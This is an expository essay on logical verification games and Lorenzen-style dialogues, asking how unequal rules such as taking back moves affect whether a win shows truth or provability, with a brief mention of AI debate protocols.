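# Unequal rules in proof and debate games, and whether the winner is the player defending the truth

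## What is a verification game, and what could a win in it show?

A verification game is a two-player game in which one player defends a claim, the other attacks it, and an observer uses the result to judge the claim. Logicians have used such games since the late 1950s to explain what makes a sentence true. Computer scientists use them to check answers that would take too long to work out, and since 2018 AI safety researchers have studied debates between AI systems as a way for people to judge questions they couldn't answer alone. In each case, the players' moves gradually reduce a large question to one small enough to look up.

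The player who defends the claim is the prover, and the player who attacks it is the critic. The judge is the limited party who settles the last disputed point. Other names are common: the prover appears in the literature as Eloise, Proponent, Verifier or Alice, and the critic as Abelard, Opponent, Falsifier or Bob. (Computer scientists, confusingly, also say "verifier" for the judge.)

Many of these games give one player rights that the other lacks, such as taking back moves or questioning a copy of the opponent that has no memory of the conversation so far. Whether the winner is still the player defending the truth depends on which right it is and who holds it. It also depends on what we take a win to mean, which is best settled by looking at the game with equal rights.

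### The semantic game

Leon Henkin suggested in the late 1950s reading a string of "for every" and "there is" as a series of turns, and Jaakko Hintikka soon extended the idea to "and", "or" and "not". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, C. S. Peirce had already explained "every" and "some" in an 1898 lecture in terms of who chooses the object.

The players start with a sentence about some fixed subject matter, such as the natural numbers, and take it apart one layer at a time, from the outside in. The prover picks an object at "there is" and chooses which half to defend at "or". The critic picks the object at "for every" and the half at "and". An "and" sentence is true only if both halves are, so the critic may challenge whichever half looks weaker. The players swap roles at "not". They continue until only an atomic statement such as 3 ≤ 7 remains, which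 the judge checks. The player who is then in the prover's role wins if the statement is true, and the other player wins if it is false.

In one verification game, the prover defends the claim that a function f from natural numbers to natural numbers has a smallest value, meaning that there is an x such that f(x) ≤ f(y) for every y. The prover names x, the critic answers with y, and the judge checks whether f(x) ≤ f(y). *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (Coquand, 2026) uses a function that begins f(0) = 10, f(1) = 8, f(2) = 3, f(3) = 27. If all later values are above 3, a prover who names 2 cannot lose. A prover who names 0 loses if the critic answers 1, because 10 ≤ 8 is false, but wins if the critic carelessly answers 3, because 10 ≤ 27 is true.

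A single win therefore shows very little. *Formal Two-Party Debates*, a Northeastern University course page, concludes only that the loser has made a mistake, which may be a bad move or the choice of side. This is why Hintikka (1998), in *The games of logic and the games of inquiry*, defines truth by the existence of a winning strategy for the prover, not by the outcome of a play. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing moves that wins against every play by the other side. In the example, the prover's winning strategy is to choose the number 2.

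### Why one side always has a winning strategy

The players cannot both have a winning strategy, since they could then use them against each other and both would win. But one player must have a winning strategy, which is easiest to see in the two-move game above. Either the critic has no winning reply to some x, and the prover names that x, or the critic has a winning reply to every x and gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) observes that this is the law of excluded middle.

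In a longer game, we can find out which player has a winning strategy by working backwards from the end. We label each finished position with its winner's name, then go back one move at a time. If the player whose turn it is can move to a position with their own name on it, we give the current position that name too. Otherwise, we give it the opponent's name. The player named on the opening position has a winning strategy. This works even if players have infinitely many moves to choose from at each turn, as long as play ends after a limited number of turns. Logicians call a game determined if one of the players has a winning strategy, so all these games are determined. Textbooks usually credit this result to Ernst Zermelo in 1913, but Schwalbe and Walker's *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* found that most modern versions of "Zermelo's theorem" are only partly related to his work.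 David Gale and Frank Stewart proved a more general form in 1953.

The argument needs perfect information, meaning that each player knows all the moves so far. Suppose the critic secretly writes down 0 or 1 and the prover must guess it. The game lasts only two moves, but neither player has a winning strategy, because the guess could be right or wrong whichever number either player picks. A rule that hides moves from one player can therefore remove the guarantee that one of them has a winning strategy.

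With perfect information, a claim is true exactly when the prover has a winning strategy, and false exactly when the critic has one. This can be shown by working up from the claim's simplest parts. An "or" claim is true when at least one of its halves is true, and the prover wins by choosing a half they can win. A "for every" claim is true when all its instances are true, and the prover wins by playing the winning strategy for whichever instance the critic picks. (Choosing a strategy for each of infinitely many instances takes the axiom of choice, which says that one may pick an item from each of infinitely many sets at once.)

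### Strategies that exist but that nobody can compute

Knowing that a winning strategy exists does not give the prover a way to compute one. Suppose the prover in the minimum game has no formula for f and can only ask an oracle for its values, one at a time. Coquand (2009) points out in *A Semantics of Evidence for Classical Arithmetic* that no computable strategy then wins for the prover. Consider a program that queries f, receives the answer 1 every time, and eventually stops and names a number x. It has seen only finitely many values, so some function agrees with all of them, equals 1 at x, and equals 0 at a number the program never queried. The program loses against that function. Each f has a winning number, but no single computable method finds one for every f, at least while the prover's first answer is final.

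In 1957 Michael Rabin found a game in which one player has a winning strategy but no computable one, even with full knowledge of the rules. Suppes (1958) sketched the proof in a review. One can read the game as a contest over the claim that for every i there is a j such that i + j is not a value of g, where g is a particular computable function. The critic picks i, the prover picks j, and the critic wins by finding a k with g(k) = i + j. Rabin chose g so that infinitely many numbers are missing from its values, yet no program can list an infinite collection of the missing ones. The claim is true because there are missing numbers beyond any i. But a computable winning strategy for the prover, run on i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, would list infinitely many missing numbers, which no program can do. Rabin also showed that a critic who repeatedly faces the same computable strategy can work out how to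 beat it after finitely many games.

When a game can go on forever, its winning strategies can be much further from computable. Blass (1972), in *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, showed that a game with computable rules may require a winning strategy from an arbitrarily high level of the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, a long series of increasingly uncomputable problems.

### Truth, proof and what a critic can afford

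Anyone who uses a game to explain something should say what a player achieves by winning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of what winning achieves the Dawkins question, after Richard Dawkins, who raised it about the games of evolutionary biology. Hintikka's answer was that the prover is seeking objects and the critic is a hostile Nature that cannot be relied on to supply them. The encyclopedia entry argues that this is unconvincing because nothing in the game corresponds to seeking.

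A win by the prover could mean that the claim is true, that some stated system of axioms proves it, or merely that the critic lacked the resources to refute it. One of these can hold without the others, and the differences matter for every unequal rule.

A statement can be provable even when the player defending it has no computable winning strategy. Soloviev (2022), in *The Verifier-Falsifier Games with Restrictions on Computational Complexity of Strategies*, discusses the statement that for every program and every input there is a y such that, for every z, either the program has halted by step y or it has not halted by step z. This is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. If the program halts, y can be the step at which it does so, and if it never halts, any y will do. But a prover with a computable winning strategy could calculate that y,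 run the program for y steps, and find out whether it ever halts. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this in general, so no such strategy exists.

Some sentences also have a computable winning strategy but no proof. Boyer and Sandu (2012), in *Between proof and truth*, show that no sound and effective proof procedure captures all the arithmetical claims that a prover can win by computation. For example, the prover can win a claim of the form "for every x there is exactly one y such that F(x, y)" by computation exactly when F defines a function that some program computes for every input. A sound and effective procedure that proved all of these claims would yield a list of all such functions, which a standard diagonal argument rules out. To make a win mean provability, one has to change the rules, as Paul Lorenzen did with his logical dialogues.

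Hintikka also distinguishes the semantic game from "games of inquiry", in which the players take the meaning of truth for granted and try to learn which claims are true. Bonnay (2004), in *Preuves et jeux sémantiques*, calls the first kind of game truth-constituting and the second truth-seeking. A judge who watches two real players and then announces a verdict is conducting an inquiry, so the players' limits can affect the verdict.

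The Northeastern course page gives the example of a prover defending the claim that n^0.1 eventually stays below some fixed multiple of 1000 + (log n)³. The claim is false because any positive power of n eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm. But if the prover proposes a multiple of 1 from n = 1000 onwards, the inequality holds up to about n = 2.08 × 10^65. A critic who tests numbers in order would not reach a counterexample in a lifetime, while one who knows some calculus can name 2.08 × 10^66 and win.

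Soloviev makes such a limit precise. Let A be the Ackermann function, and let the claim be that there is an x such that every y is at most A(x). The claim is false, since for any x, y = A(x) + 1 is a counterexample. Now suppose the critic may use only primitive recursive strategies, roughly those that a program can carry out using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. The Ackermann function outgrows all of them, so each such strategy fails at some x and the critic has no winning strategy. The prover has none either, because for any x there is a permitted critic who always answers A(x) + 1. With the critic limited in this way, the game is no longer determined, and the critic lacks a winning strategy even though the claim is false.

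### Guarantees and equilibria

Designers of verification games usually promise completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover of a true claim wins, as the prover who names 2 does in the minimum game. Soundness means that a prover of a false claim loses to some permitted critic. The Ackermann game is sound because a prover who names x loses to the critic whose constant answer is A(x) + 1. Soundness in this sense is weaker than it sounds, because beating each prover may take a different critic, and the prover may not face the right one.

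Game theory deals with what the players will actually do. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, as when a win for the prover gives the prover 1 point and the critic −1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the Stag Hunt, which is not zero-sum, each of two hunters chooses between a hare, worth 1 for certain, and a stag, worth 2 to each hunter if both hunt it and 0 to one who hunts it alone. Both taking hares is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting the stag, so showing that some behaviour is an equilibrium does not show that it will happen.

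A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does. A dominant-strategy equilibrium is a pair of such strategies, one for each player. In the minimum game, saying 2 is a dominant strategy for both players, because no first move is better for the prover and no reply catches more of the prover's possible errors.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will see it and reply as well as possible. In the Ackermann game, the player who commits first loses. If the prover commits first, the critic replies with a number above A(x). If the critic commits first to one primitive recursive rule, the prover finds an x at which the rule falls short and wins with a false claim. No pair of fixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser could have switched to a strategy that wins.

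In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) make the prover the leader in their protocol for debate between AI systems, meaning that it commits to its strategy first. Their honest prover does well against opponents of any size, given certain assumptions about the argument. They build a critic tailored to the prover by playing the prover repeatedly against itself, which they can do only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

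### The unequal powers

A player may have the right to retract moves. Bonnay and Coquand both study games in which only the prover can return to an earlier choice and choose again, now knowing the critic's replies. A stronger right, which cryptographers call rewinding, is to return the opponent to an earlier state, with no memory of the first attempt, and ask something different.

Other rules hold the opponent to earlier answers. In Pavel Pudlák's proof games, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, the critic is like an attorney who knows that the accused is guilty and tries to make the accused contradict an earlier statement. The critic keeps a record of the answers but has to drop items when memory runs short. It is clear from the outset that the critic can win, and the question is how much memory a win requires.

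A rule may also let one player choose where play continues. In earlier debate protocols, the critic chose which part of an argument the players would examine next, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues give that choice to the prover. Moving first, meaning committing to a strategy that the other side can see, is usually a disadvantage.

The last inequality is in computing power, and it need not appear in the rules. Soloviev remarks that an asymmetry such as backward moves for one player is easy to control, but that a difference in computing power is harder to detect and estimate.

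## How do the rules of a logical dialogue make winning mean provable?

The German logician Paul Lorenzen presented his dialogues at a congress in Venice in 1958. They resemble the semantic game, except that the prover has to defend the claim using only what the critic concedes, with no judge to look up whether the last atomic statement is true. If the prover can do this against every critic, the claim must hold whatever its atomic statements are about.

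Lorenzen at first wanted to define which statements are meaningful in constructive mathematics, where one may assert that an object exists only if one can construct it. He could require that any argument over a meaningful statement end with a winner and a loser. He could not require that the statement have a proof or a refutation, because no general method decides which statements have one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) explains. According to Krabbe's *Dialogue Logic Restituted*, justifying a system of logic was only Lorenzen's secondary goal.

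### Attack and defence

Each connective comes with a way to attack a claim and, except for "not", a way to answer the attack.

| Claim | Attack | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for A, or ask for B | Assert the requested half |
| A or B | Ask which | Assert A, or assert B |
| If A then B | Assert A | Assert B |
| Not A | Assert A | None |
| Everything has property A | Name an object t | Assert that t has property A |
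| Something has property A | Ask for an example | Name an object t and assert that it has property A |

These rules are the same whichever player makes the claim. A player whose claim "not A" is attacked cannot answer the attack, but may be able to attack A in turn.

The logician Wilfrid Hodges objected that a critic who attacks "if A then B" by asserting A is helping the prover. Krabbe agrees that "attack" is a poor word and prefers "challenge". But the players still have opposite aims, and the critic helps only because the rules offer no move that would help the prover less.

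### Rules that treat the players differently

Structural rules set when and how often a player may attack or answer, which the table does not cover. Walter Felscher published the standard set in 1985, and *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games* (Alama, 2013) lists its rules. An attack is open until the other player answers it.

- Atom rule: the prover may assert an atomic statement only after the critic has asserted it.
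- Latest-attack rule: a player may answer only the latest open attack.
- One-answer rule: a player may answer each attack only once.
- One-attack rule: the critic may attack each of the prover's assertions only once.
- Last-move rule: the critic may react only to the prover's last move.

The two limits on answers apply to both players. The atom rule restricts only the prover, while the one-attack and last-move rules restrict only the critic. The prover may therefore attack the same statement again and again. The prover wins if the critic runs out of legal moves, and an endless play does not count as a win. (Some later versions make every play finite by having the players choose at the start how often they may repeat themselves.)

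The atom rule takes the place of the judge in the semantic game. Suppose the prover claims "if p, then if q then p". The critic attacks by asserting p, and the prover answers "if q then p". The critic attacks that by asserting q, and the prover answers p, which is allowed because the critic has already asserted it. Neither player can attack an atomic statement, so the critic has no move left and the prover wins without anyone checking whether p is true. By the same rule, a prover can't win by claiming only an atomic statement, even a true one, because the critic has not yet asserted anything to copy.

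As in the semantic game, a player may win a single play by luck. If the claim is "p and (if p then p)", a critic who asks for the right half loses, but one who asks for the left half wins at once. So logicians again look at winning strategies.

### From strategies to proofs and back

Felscher proved that the prover has a winning strategy for a claim exactly when the claim is provable in intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics. In this logic, a proof of "A or B" has to provide a proof of A or a proof of B, so "p or not p" is not a general law. Kuno Lorenz, who developed the dialogues with Lorenzen, had already asserted the equivalence, but Alama notes that Lorenz's proof had gaps. Felscher showed how to convert any winning strategy into a proof and any proof into a winning strategy.

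An example from Sørensen and Urzyczyn, in *Sequent Calculus, Dialogues, and Cut-Elimination*, shows why this is possible. The claim is ((p → p) → q) → q, where the arrow means "if … then". The critic attacks by asserting (p → p) → q, so the prover now has to establish q. The prover can't assert q until the critic does, so the prover attacks the critic's assertion by asserting p → p. The critic can then either assert q or attack p → p by asserting p. Either way, the prover repeats what the critic has just asserted and wins.

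The same claim can also be proved in sequent calculus. A sequent such as A, B ⊢ C means that C follows from A and B together. The calculus starts from trivial sequents such as p ⊢ p and has rules for deriving further ones. From p ⊢ p we get ⊢ p → p, which needs no assumptions. Combining this with q ⊢ q gives (p → p) → q ⊢ q, and one more step gives ⊢ ((p → p) → q) → q. The two trivial sequents at the start of this proof, p ⊢ p and q ⊢ q, match the two ways the play can end.

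To turn a winning strategy into a proof, we write down a sequent for each position in which it is the prover's turn. The critic's assertions so far go on the left, and whatever the prover is entitled to assert goes on the right. When the prover asserts something, the strategy branches once for each attack the critic could make on it, and when the prover attacks something, it branches once for each answer or counterattack. The sequent calculus has a rule for each of these moves, and the branches are the rule's premises. Every branch ends with the prover copying an atomic statement, which gives a trivial sequent.

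The prover turns a proof into a strategy by reading it from the conclusion upwards. The last rule used in the proof determines the prover's move, and the critic's reply determines which premise to go to next. The proof is finite, so the prover eventually reaches a trivial sequent and wins by copying.

This works only for proofs without lemmas. In sequent calculus, a rule called cut allows one to prove a lemma, use it, and leave it out of the conclusion. A dialogue has no such move, because the players only assert parts or instances of the original claim. The same claims are still provable without cut, because any proof that uses it can be rewritten without it, as Sørensen and Urzyczyn prove for their version of the calculus.

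Sørensen and Urzyczyn give the details for classical logic and remark that the intuitionistic case needs some adjustments. In the classical calculus, the right side of a sequent may list several statements, at least one of which must follow from the left side. The usual intuitionistic calculus allows at most one. The latest-attack rule has a similar effect in a dialogue. After a new attack, the prover can no longer answer older ones, and so has only one attack to answer at a time.

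### "p or not p" with and without the limits

Suppose the prover claims "p or not p" under Felscher's rules. The critic asks which half the prover will defend. The prover can't say p because the critic hasn't asserted it, so the prover says "not p". The critic attacks this by asserting p. The prover can't answer, because an attack on a negation has no answer, and can't attack p, because p is atomic.

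The prover would now like to return to the critic's question and answer "p", which the critic has just asserted. The one-answer rule forbids this because the prover has already answered the question. The latest-attack rule also forbids it, because the attack on "not p" came later and is still open. The prover has no legal move and loses.

Suppose we free the prover from both limits but keep them for the critic. The play is the same until the critic asserts p. The prover then goes back to the question, answers p, and wins because the critic has no legal move left. The critic could not have avoided this, because it had only one legal move at each turn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* reports that under these looser rules the prover has a winning strategy for exactly the claims that classical logic proves.

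In classical logic, "p or not p" is true whether or not p is. The critic's win under Felscher's rules therefore shows only that intuitionistic logic does not prove the claim, not that the claim is false. Under the looser rules, the prover wins without showing which half is true, by asserting "not p", abandoning it, and then reusing the critic's assertion of p. Someone who expects a proof of "p or not p" to settle which half holds will object to this win, but there is no reason to object if the aim is only to know that the claim can't be false. The looser rules do not let the prover win claims that could be false, since classical logic proves no such claims.

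Sara Uckelman and Jesse Alama worked through the combinations of keeping and dropping these limits on a research blog in 2011. Dropping only the one-answer rule changes nothing. An answered attack is no longer open, so the latest-attack rule already forbids answering it again.

Dropping only the latest-attack rule lets the prover win "if not not p, then p". The critic attacks by asserting "not not p", the prover attacks that with "not p", and the critic attacks that with p. The prover then uses p to answer the critic's first attack, which is still unanswered. The prover still can't win "p or not p", because that requires answering the same attack twice. But Uckelman and Alama's *Farewell to dialogues* (2011) records that the prover can win the claim that "if not not p, then p" implies "p or not p". So the prover can sometimes win both A and "if A then B" but not B, which makes it hard to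 call the set of winnable claims a logic.

Felscher's rules limit how often the prover may answer but not how often the prover may attack, and a second attack can sometimes stand in for a second answer. For example, intuitionistic logic does prove "not not (p or not p)". The critic attacks this claim by asserting "not (p or not p)", and the prover attacks that by asserting "p or not p". The critic asks which half the prover will defend, the prover says "not p", and the critic asserts p. The prover got stuck here before, but can now attack "not (p or not p)" a second time by asserting "p or not p" again. The critic must ask again which half, and the prover may answer p because this is a new question.

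In *Playing Lorenzen Dialogue Games on the Web*, Alama and Uckelman conjectured that winning strategies never repeat a move, based on their experience with a website they built to search for such strategies. They later found a counterexample to this conjecture.

### Are the structural rules arbitrary?

If the designers of a dialogue chose its rules to get intuitionistic logic, Felscher's theorem is a weak argument for it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* says that the rules should be designed so that completing a dialogue in a certain way proves the claim valid. Krabbe admits that most people in the field, himself included, are pleased when their rules yield intuitionistic logic. If the rules don't, any other familiar logic will do, since matching the rules to it gives them a theorem to publish.

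Alama thinks that some of the rules "appear to be arbitrary", and finds that small changes to them have hard-to-predict effects. For example, if we drop the last-move rule and the two limits on answers for both players, the critic can repeat an answer to an attack whenever they like, so once they have answered one, the play never ends and the prover never wins. The resulting logic is therefore not classical, although one might expect it to be, since both players have only gained freedom. The prover can still win "if p, then not not p", where the critic never needs to answer anything. If we replace p with "p and p", the prover has to ask the critic for one of the halves, and the critic can then stall forever. So whether the prover can win depends on whether p is atomic, which should not matter in a logic. Restoring the last-move rule removes the problem and gives classical logic.

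Alama also tried to design rules for a logic between the intuitionistic and the classical one, in which "not p or not not p" is a law but "p or not p" is not. Alama let the prover assert an atomic p if the critic had asserted either p or "not p". This made "not p or not not p" winnable, as intended. Unfortunately, it also made "if not p, then p" winnable, since the critic has to attack by asserting "not p" and the prover may then say p.

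Alama had more success with a similar change, which let the prover assert p if the critic had asserted p or "not not p". The change was meant to capture a logic in which "if not not p, then p" holds for atomic statements only. Alama proved that every claim the prover can win under this rule belongs to that logic, but could only conjecture that the prover can win every claim in it.

Alama wants a theory that predicts which sets of rules behave well. One test is whether a prover who can win A and "if A then B" can always win B. Felscher's theorem guarantees this for his rules, but it relies on facts about proofs. Alama did not find a complete argument that works directly on strategies, even for classical logic. Needing proof theory to show that the rules pass this test is awkward if dialogues are meant to explain what proof is.

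Alama points out that other systems are just as sensitive to small changes. Adding a single axiom to intuitionistic logic can turn it into classical logic, and so can allowing more than one statement on the right side of a sequent. I think this sensitivity is a weaker objection to dialogues than the lack of a reason to prefer one set of rules.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that dialogues alone can't be a foundation for intuitionistic logic, since a change in the rules gives classical logic instead. Anyone who wants such a foundation has to justify Felscher's particular rules. Felscher tried to do this in 1986, using the notions of contention, hypothesis and relevance. Krabbe is less troubled by the classical variant, which Lorenzen had mentioned in his first paper on dialogues. Krabbe thinks it unsurprising that different rules suit different uses of language.

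Krabbe's own defence of unequal rules starts from a kind of argument in which the players' positions are already unequal. Suppose a doubter wants to show a theist that the theist's beliefs lead to problems. The doubter puts forward the statement that if God is omnipotent, God can create a stone that God cannot lift. This makes the doubter the prover, but the doubter need not believe the statement. They only have to show that the theist, who plays the critic, can't reject it while keeping beliefs already granted. In such an argument, it makes sense that the prover may rely only on atomic statements that the critic has conceded.

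This is a good reason for the atom rule, but it doesn't determine how often the prover may answer the same question. A doubter could try to corner the theist under either the intuitionistic or the classical rules, and the theist's beliefs might include classical logic.

According to the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, whose account is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deduction began as a kind of conversation between a prover and a sceptic. The sceptic grants the premises and then questions each step, asking why it follows or offering a counterexample. Over time the sceptic's role became part of the method of proof, as what Dutilh Novaes calls the built-in opponent. A mathematician who writes a proof without gaps has therefore already answered every objection a sceptic could raise.

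This would explain why proofs correspond to winning strategies rather than single wins, since a critic in an actual play may never raise the objection that matters. But it does not justify the dialogue rules independently. According to the encyclopedia entry, the built-in opponent usually takes its rules from natural deduction, an existing system of proof. So someone who doubts that "p or not p" is a law of logic will also doubt that a sceptic should be required to accept it.

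## What changes when the prover may take back moves?

In Lorenzen's dialogues, a prover who may answer the same question twice can win every claim that classical logic proves. Thierry Coquand gave the prover a similar right in the semantic game, where a judge looks up whether atomic statements are true. The critic does not get this right, and Coquand admits that the game becomes "rather unfair" to the critic. Coquand found the idea of taking back moves in Gerhard Gentzen's first proof that arithmetic is consistent, and in lecture slides he traces going back and learning to David Hilbert's work on the foundations of arithmetic.

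### Coquand's game

Coquand writes an arithmetical claim as a tree of "and"s and "or"s. "For every y" becomes an "and" and "there is an x" becomes an "or", each with one branch for each number. Negations move inwards until they reach the atomic statements at the tips of the tree.

- At an "and", the critic picks a branch and play continues from there.
- At an "or", the prover picks a branch. If the branch is an atomic statement, the game ends, and the prover wins if the statement is true.
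- If the prover's branch is an "and", the critic must immediately pick one of its branches. The prover then either continues from the position the critic picked or goes back to the old "or" and picks again.

The prover's earlier options stay open for the rest of the game, so the prover can go back several steps and resume an abandoned line of play. The critic has to answer the prover's latest move and can't revise an answer. A winning strategy for the prover must bring every play to an end, so the prover can't escape defeat by going back forever.

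Suppose f(0) = 10, f(1) = 8, f(2) = 3 and f(3) = 27, and the prover again claims that f has a smallest value. The prover knows nothing about f and starts by naming 0. If the critic answers 1, 10 ≤ 8 is false, so the prover goes back and names 1, the critic's own number. If the critic answers 2, 8 ≤ 3 is false, so the prover goes back and names 2. If the critic now answers 3, 3 ≤ 27 is true and the prover wins.

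The same method works for every f. Each time the prover goes back, it moves to a number where f is smaller, and the values of f are natural numbers, so they can't keep decreasing forever. In this example the prover goes back at most 10 times, because f(0) = 10. When the prover's first answer was final, no program could win this game for every f just by querying its values. Now a program can, because the critic has to supply the information that the prover lacks.

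The prover may win without finding the minimum. If f(4) = 0, the smallest value is not at 2, but the prover still wins with 2 if the critic answers 3 instead of 4. So the prover's last number doesn't reliably locate the minimum. The strategy shows only that a minimum exists, because any critic who refutes the prover's number has to name another number where f is smaller.

### Why false claims still lose

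Taking back moves does not help the prover of a false arithmetical claim. If an "or" is false, all its branches are false, and whichever one the prover picks, the critic can answer with a false branch of it. The prover can then continue from that false position or return to the old options, which are all false too. So the prover never reaches a true atomic statement, however often they go back. This assumes the critic can always find the false branch, which may be more than any program can do. If the claim is true, the prover can already win without going back. The same claims are therefore winnable in both games, as long as we don't ask whether the players can compute their strategies.

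Letting the prover take back moves changes how much it has to compute. One example is the earlier claim that for every program and input there is a y such that, for every z, the program has halted by step y or has not halted by step z. Under Coquand's rules, the prover now has a computable winning strategy. It first names y = 0 and waits for the critic's z. If the program has not halted by step z, the prover wins. If it has, the prover goes back, names that z as the new y, and wins. Only the critic's choice of z can show the prover that the program halts.

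### A lemma as a debate

Lorenzen's dialogues have no move for using a lemma. Coquand's game handles lemmas by letting a strategy for proving the lemma play against a strategy for using it, and he considers this to be what his game adds to Lorenzen's work.

Suppose we want a number u such that f(u) ≤ f(u + 1). This is easy if we know that f has a smallest value, since we can take u to be a number where f has that value. The player who uses the lemma therefore asks the lemma's defender for such a number n. If f(n) ≤ f(n + 1), the user announces u = n. If not, the user offers n + 1 as a counterexample to the defender's answer. The defender plays the strategy described above. With the same f, the debate goes like this:

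| Move | Player | What the player does | Move it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Asks where f is smallest | Start |
| 2 | Defender | Names 0 | 1 |
| 3 | User | Objects that f(1) is smaller | 2 |
| 4 | Defender | Goes back and names 1 | 1 |
| 5 | User | Objects that f(2) is smaller | 4 |
| 6 | Defender | Goes back and names 2 | 1 |
| 7 | User | Announces u = 2, because 3 ≤ 27 | Start |

The last column lists what logicians call pointers, which are needed because a move doesn't have to answer the one just before it. In this example only the defender changes an answer, but both players may do so. In another of Coquand's examples, the user wants three increasing positions at which the values of f never fall, and the lemma is that f has a smallest value from any point onwards. The user asks about one starting point, drops it to ask about another, and later returns to the first with an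 objection. For a function that begins 10, 5, 3, 7, 4, 11, this debate takes 19 moves and ends with positions 2, 4 and 5, where the values are 3, 4 and 11.

Each strategy was designed to beat an opponent who never takes back a move. It can also cope with one who does, because a player looks at only part of the record, called the view. To find the view, a player starts from the opponent's last move and follows its pointer to the player's own move that it answers. The player then looks at the opponent's move just before that one, follows its pointer, and continues in this way to the start. Before move 7, the user's view contains the question and the answer 2, but not the answers 0 and 1, which the defender has withdrawn. Before move 6, the defender's view contains the question and both objections. In each view, the opponent appears never to have taken anything back.

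It is still not obvious that such a debate must end, because each player could keep reopening questions that the other thought closed. Coquand's proof uses ordinals, which continue the natural numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. For any winning strategy, we can label the player's moves with ordinals that decrease from each move to the next in the player's view.

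The deepest moves are those furthest from the start when we follow the pointers. Nobody can answer them, so we can delete each one together with everything back to the move it answers. The remaining sequence has the pointers of a possible debate about a claim with one layer fewer, and its labels still fall in the same way. As the original debate continues, the remaining sequence either gets longer or changes to one whose labels come earlier in a kind of dictionary order. If debates with fewer layers always end, neither can happen forever. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that every debate between winning strategies ends.

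When the debate about f ends, the user must have found u, because the defender's strategy can't lose. The debate therefore computes u from a proof that doesn't include a way to find it. This method also works when someone proves a claim both from an assumption and from its negation. Coquand cites Georg Kreisel's example of a theorem about prime numbers that J. E. Littlewood deduced both from the Riemann hypothesis and from its negation.

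### Does a win show truth or provability?

Coquand's result about lemmas lets us turn any proof in Peano arithmetic into a computable winning strategy for the prover. We first expand the proof into an infinite tree, which proves "every number has property A" with a separate branch for each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Logicians call this step the ω-rule. We then no longer need induction as an axiom, because we can prove A(3), for example, from A(0) by applying the induction step three times. Next, we eliminate the lemmas by debate, which leaves a tree that gives the prover a reply to everything the critic might pick. Frittaion (2024) explains in *Peano Arithmetic, games and descent recursion* that the winning strategies correspond to infinite proofs without lemmas, and the debates to Gentzen's procedure for removing them.

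The converse doesn't hold, because the prover can have a computable winning strategy for a claim that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove. One example is the claim that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. The critic names a number, the judge checks it, and the prover doesn't have to do anything. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the prover always wins, but Kurt Gödel showed that in that case Peano arithmetic can't prove the claim.

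In fact, every true arithmetical claim has a computable winning strategy if the prover may go back. This follows from a theorem that Joseph Shoenfield published in 1959. Frittaion (2021) sketches a proof by exhaustive search in *Completeness of the primitive recursive ω-rule*. The search keeps a list of statements, at least one of which should be true, and breaks them down in turn:

1. If the statement is "A or B", put both A and B on the list.
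2. If it is "A and B", or begins with "for every", make a separate copy of the list for each part or instance.
3. If it begins with "there is", add the first instance not yet on the list, and move the original statement to the end so that its turn comes round again.
4. Stop working on a list when it contains a true atomic statement.

When the prover may take back moves, they have a computable winning strategy exactly when the claim is true. They try 0, 1, 2 and so on at every choice, and return to each choice often enough that no option is put off forever. If the claim is true, every branch of this search eventually stops. Berardi (2016), in *A Sound, Complete and Effective Second Order Game Semantics*, extends the match between winning and truth to claims about properties of numbers as well as numbers. There too, whenever the prover has a winning strategy, they have one that uses only primitive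 recursion.

The searching prover wins because the claim is true, and doesn't need to know why. Suppose f has the value 10 everywhere except at 1,000,000, where it is 0. If the critic always answers 1,000,000, a prover who tries every number in order goes back a million times, while one who adopts the critic's number goes back once. Aschieri (2011), in *Interactive Learning Based Realizability and 1-Backtracking Games*, prefers the second strategy because it comes from the proof, lets the prover learn from the critic, and requires going back at most f(0) times. We can't give such a limit for exhaustive search without knowing more about f.

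This suggests using limits to separate provable claims from merely true ones. The relevant ordinal is ε₀, the first one beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gentzen showed that Peano arithmetic can prove induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (2017) restates the result that any proof in Peano arithmetic can be converted into a lemma-free infinite proof of height below ε₀.

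But low height is not enough to make a claim provable. Frittaion points out that exhaustive search gives every true claim a proof of height below ω·(n + 1), where n measures the claim's logical complexity, and this is far below ε₀. However, we can't always compute how much height remains at each position. If we could do this for every true claim, using labels below some fixed computable ordinal, we could define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

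Requiring computable labels below ε₀ therefore rules out some true claims, but not the unprovable claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For that claim, the label can be 1 before the critic names a number and 0 afterwards. To get exactly the provable claims, we also have to require that Peano arithmetic can prove three things about the strategy: it obeys the rules, it ends only in true statements, and its labels start below some ordinal smaller than ε₀ and keep falling. Every proof in Peano arithmetic gives such a strategy. Conversely, given such a strategy, Peano arithmetic can prove that the labels run out, and therefore that the claim is true.

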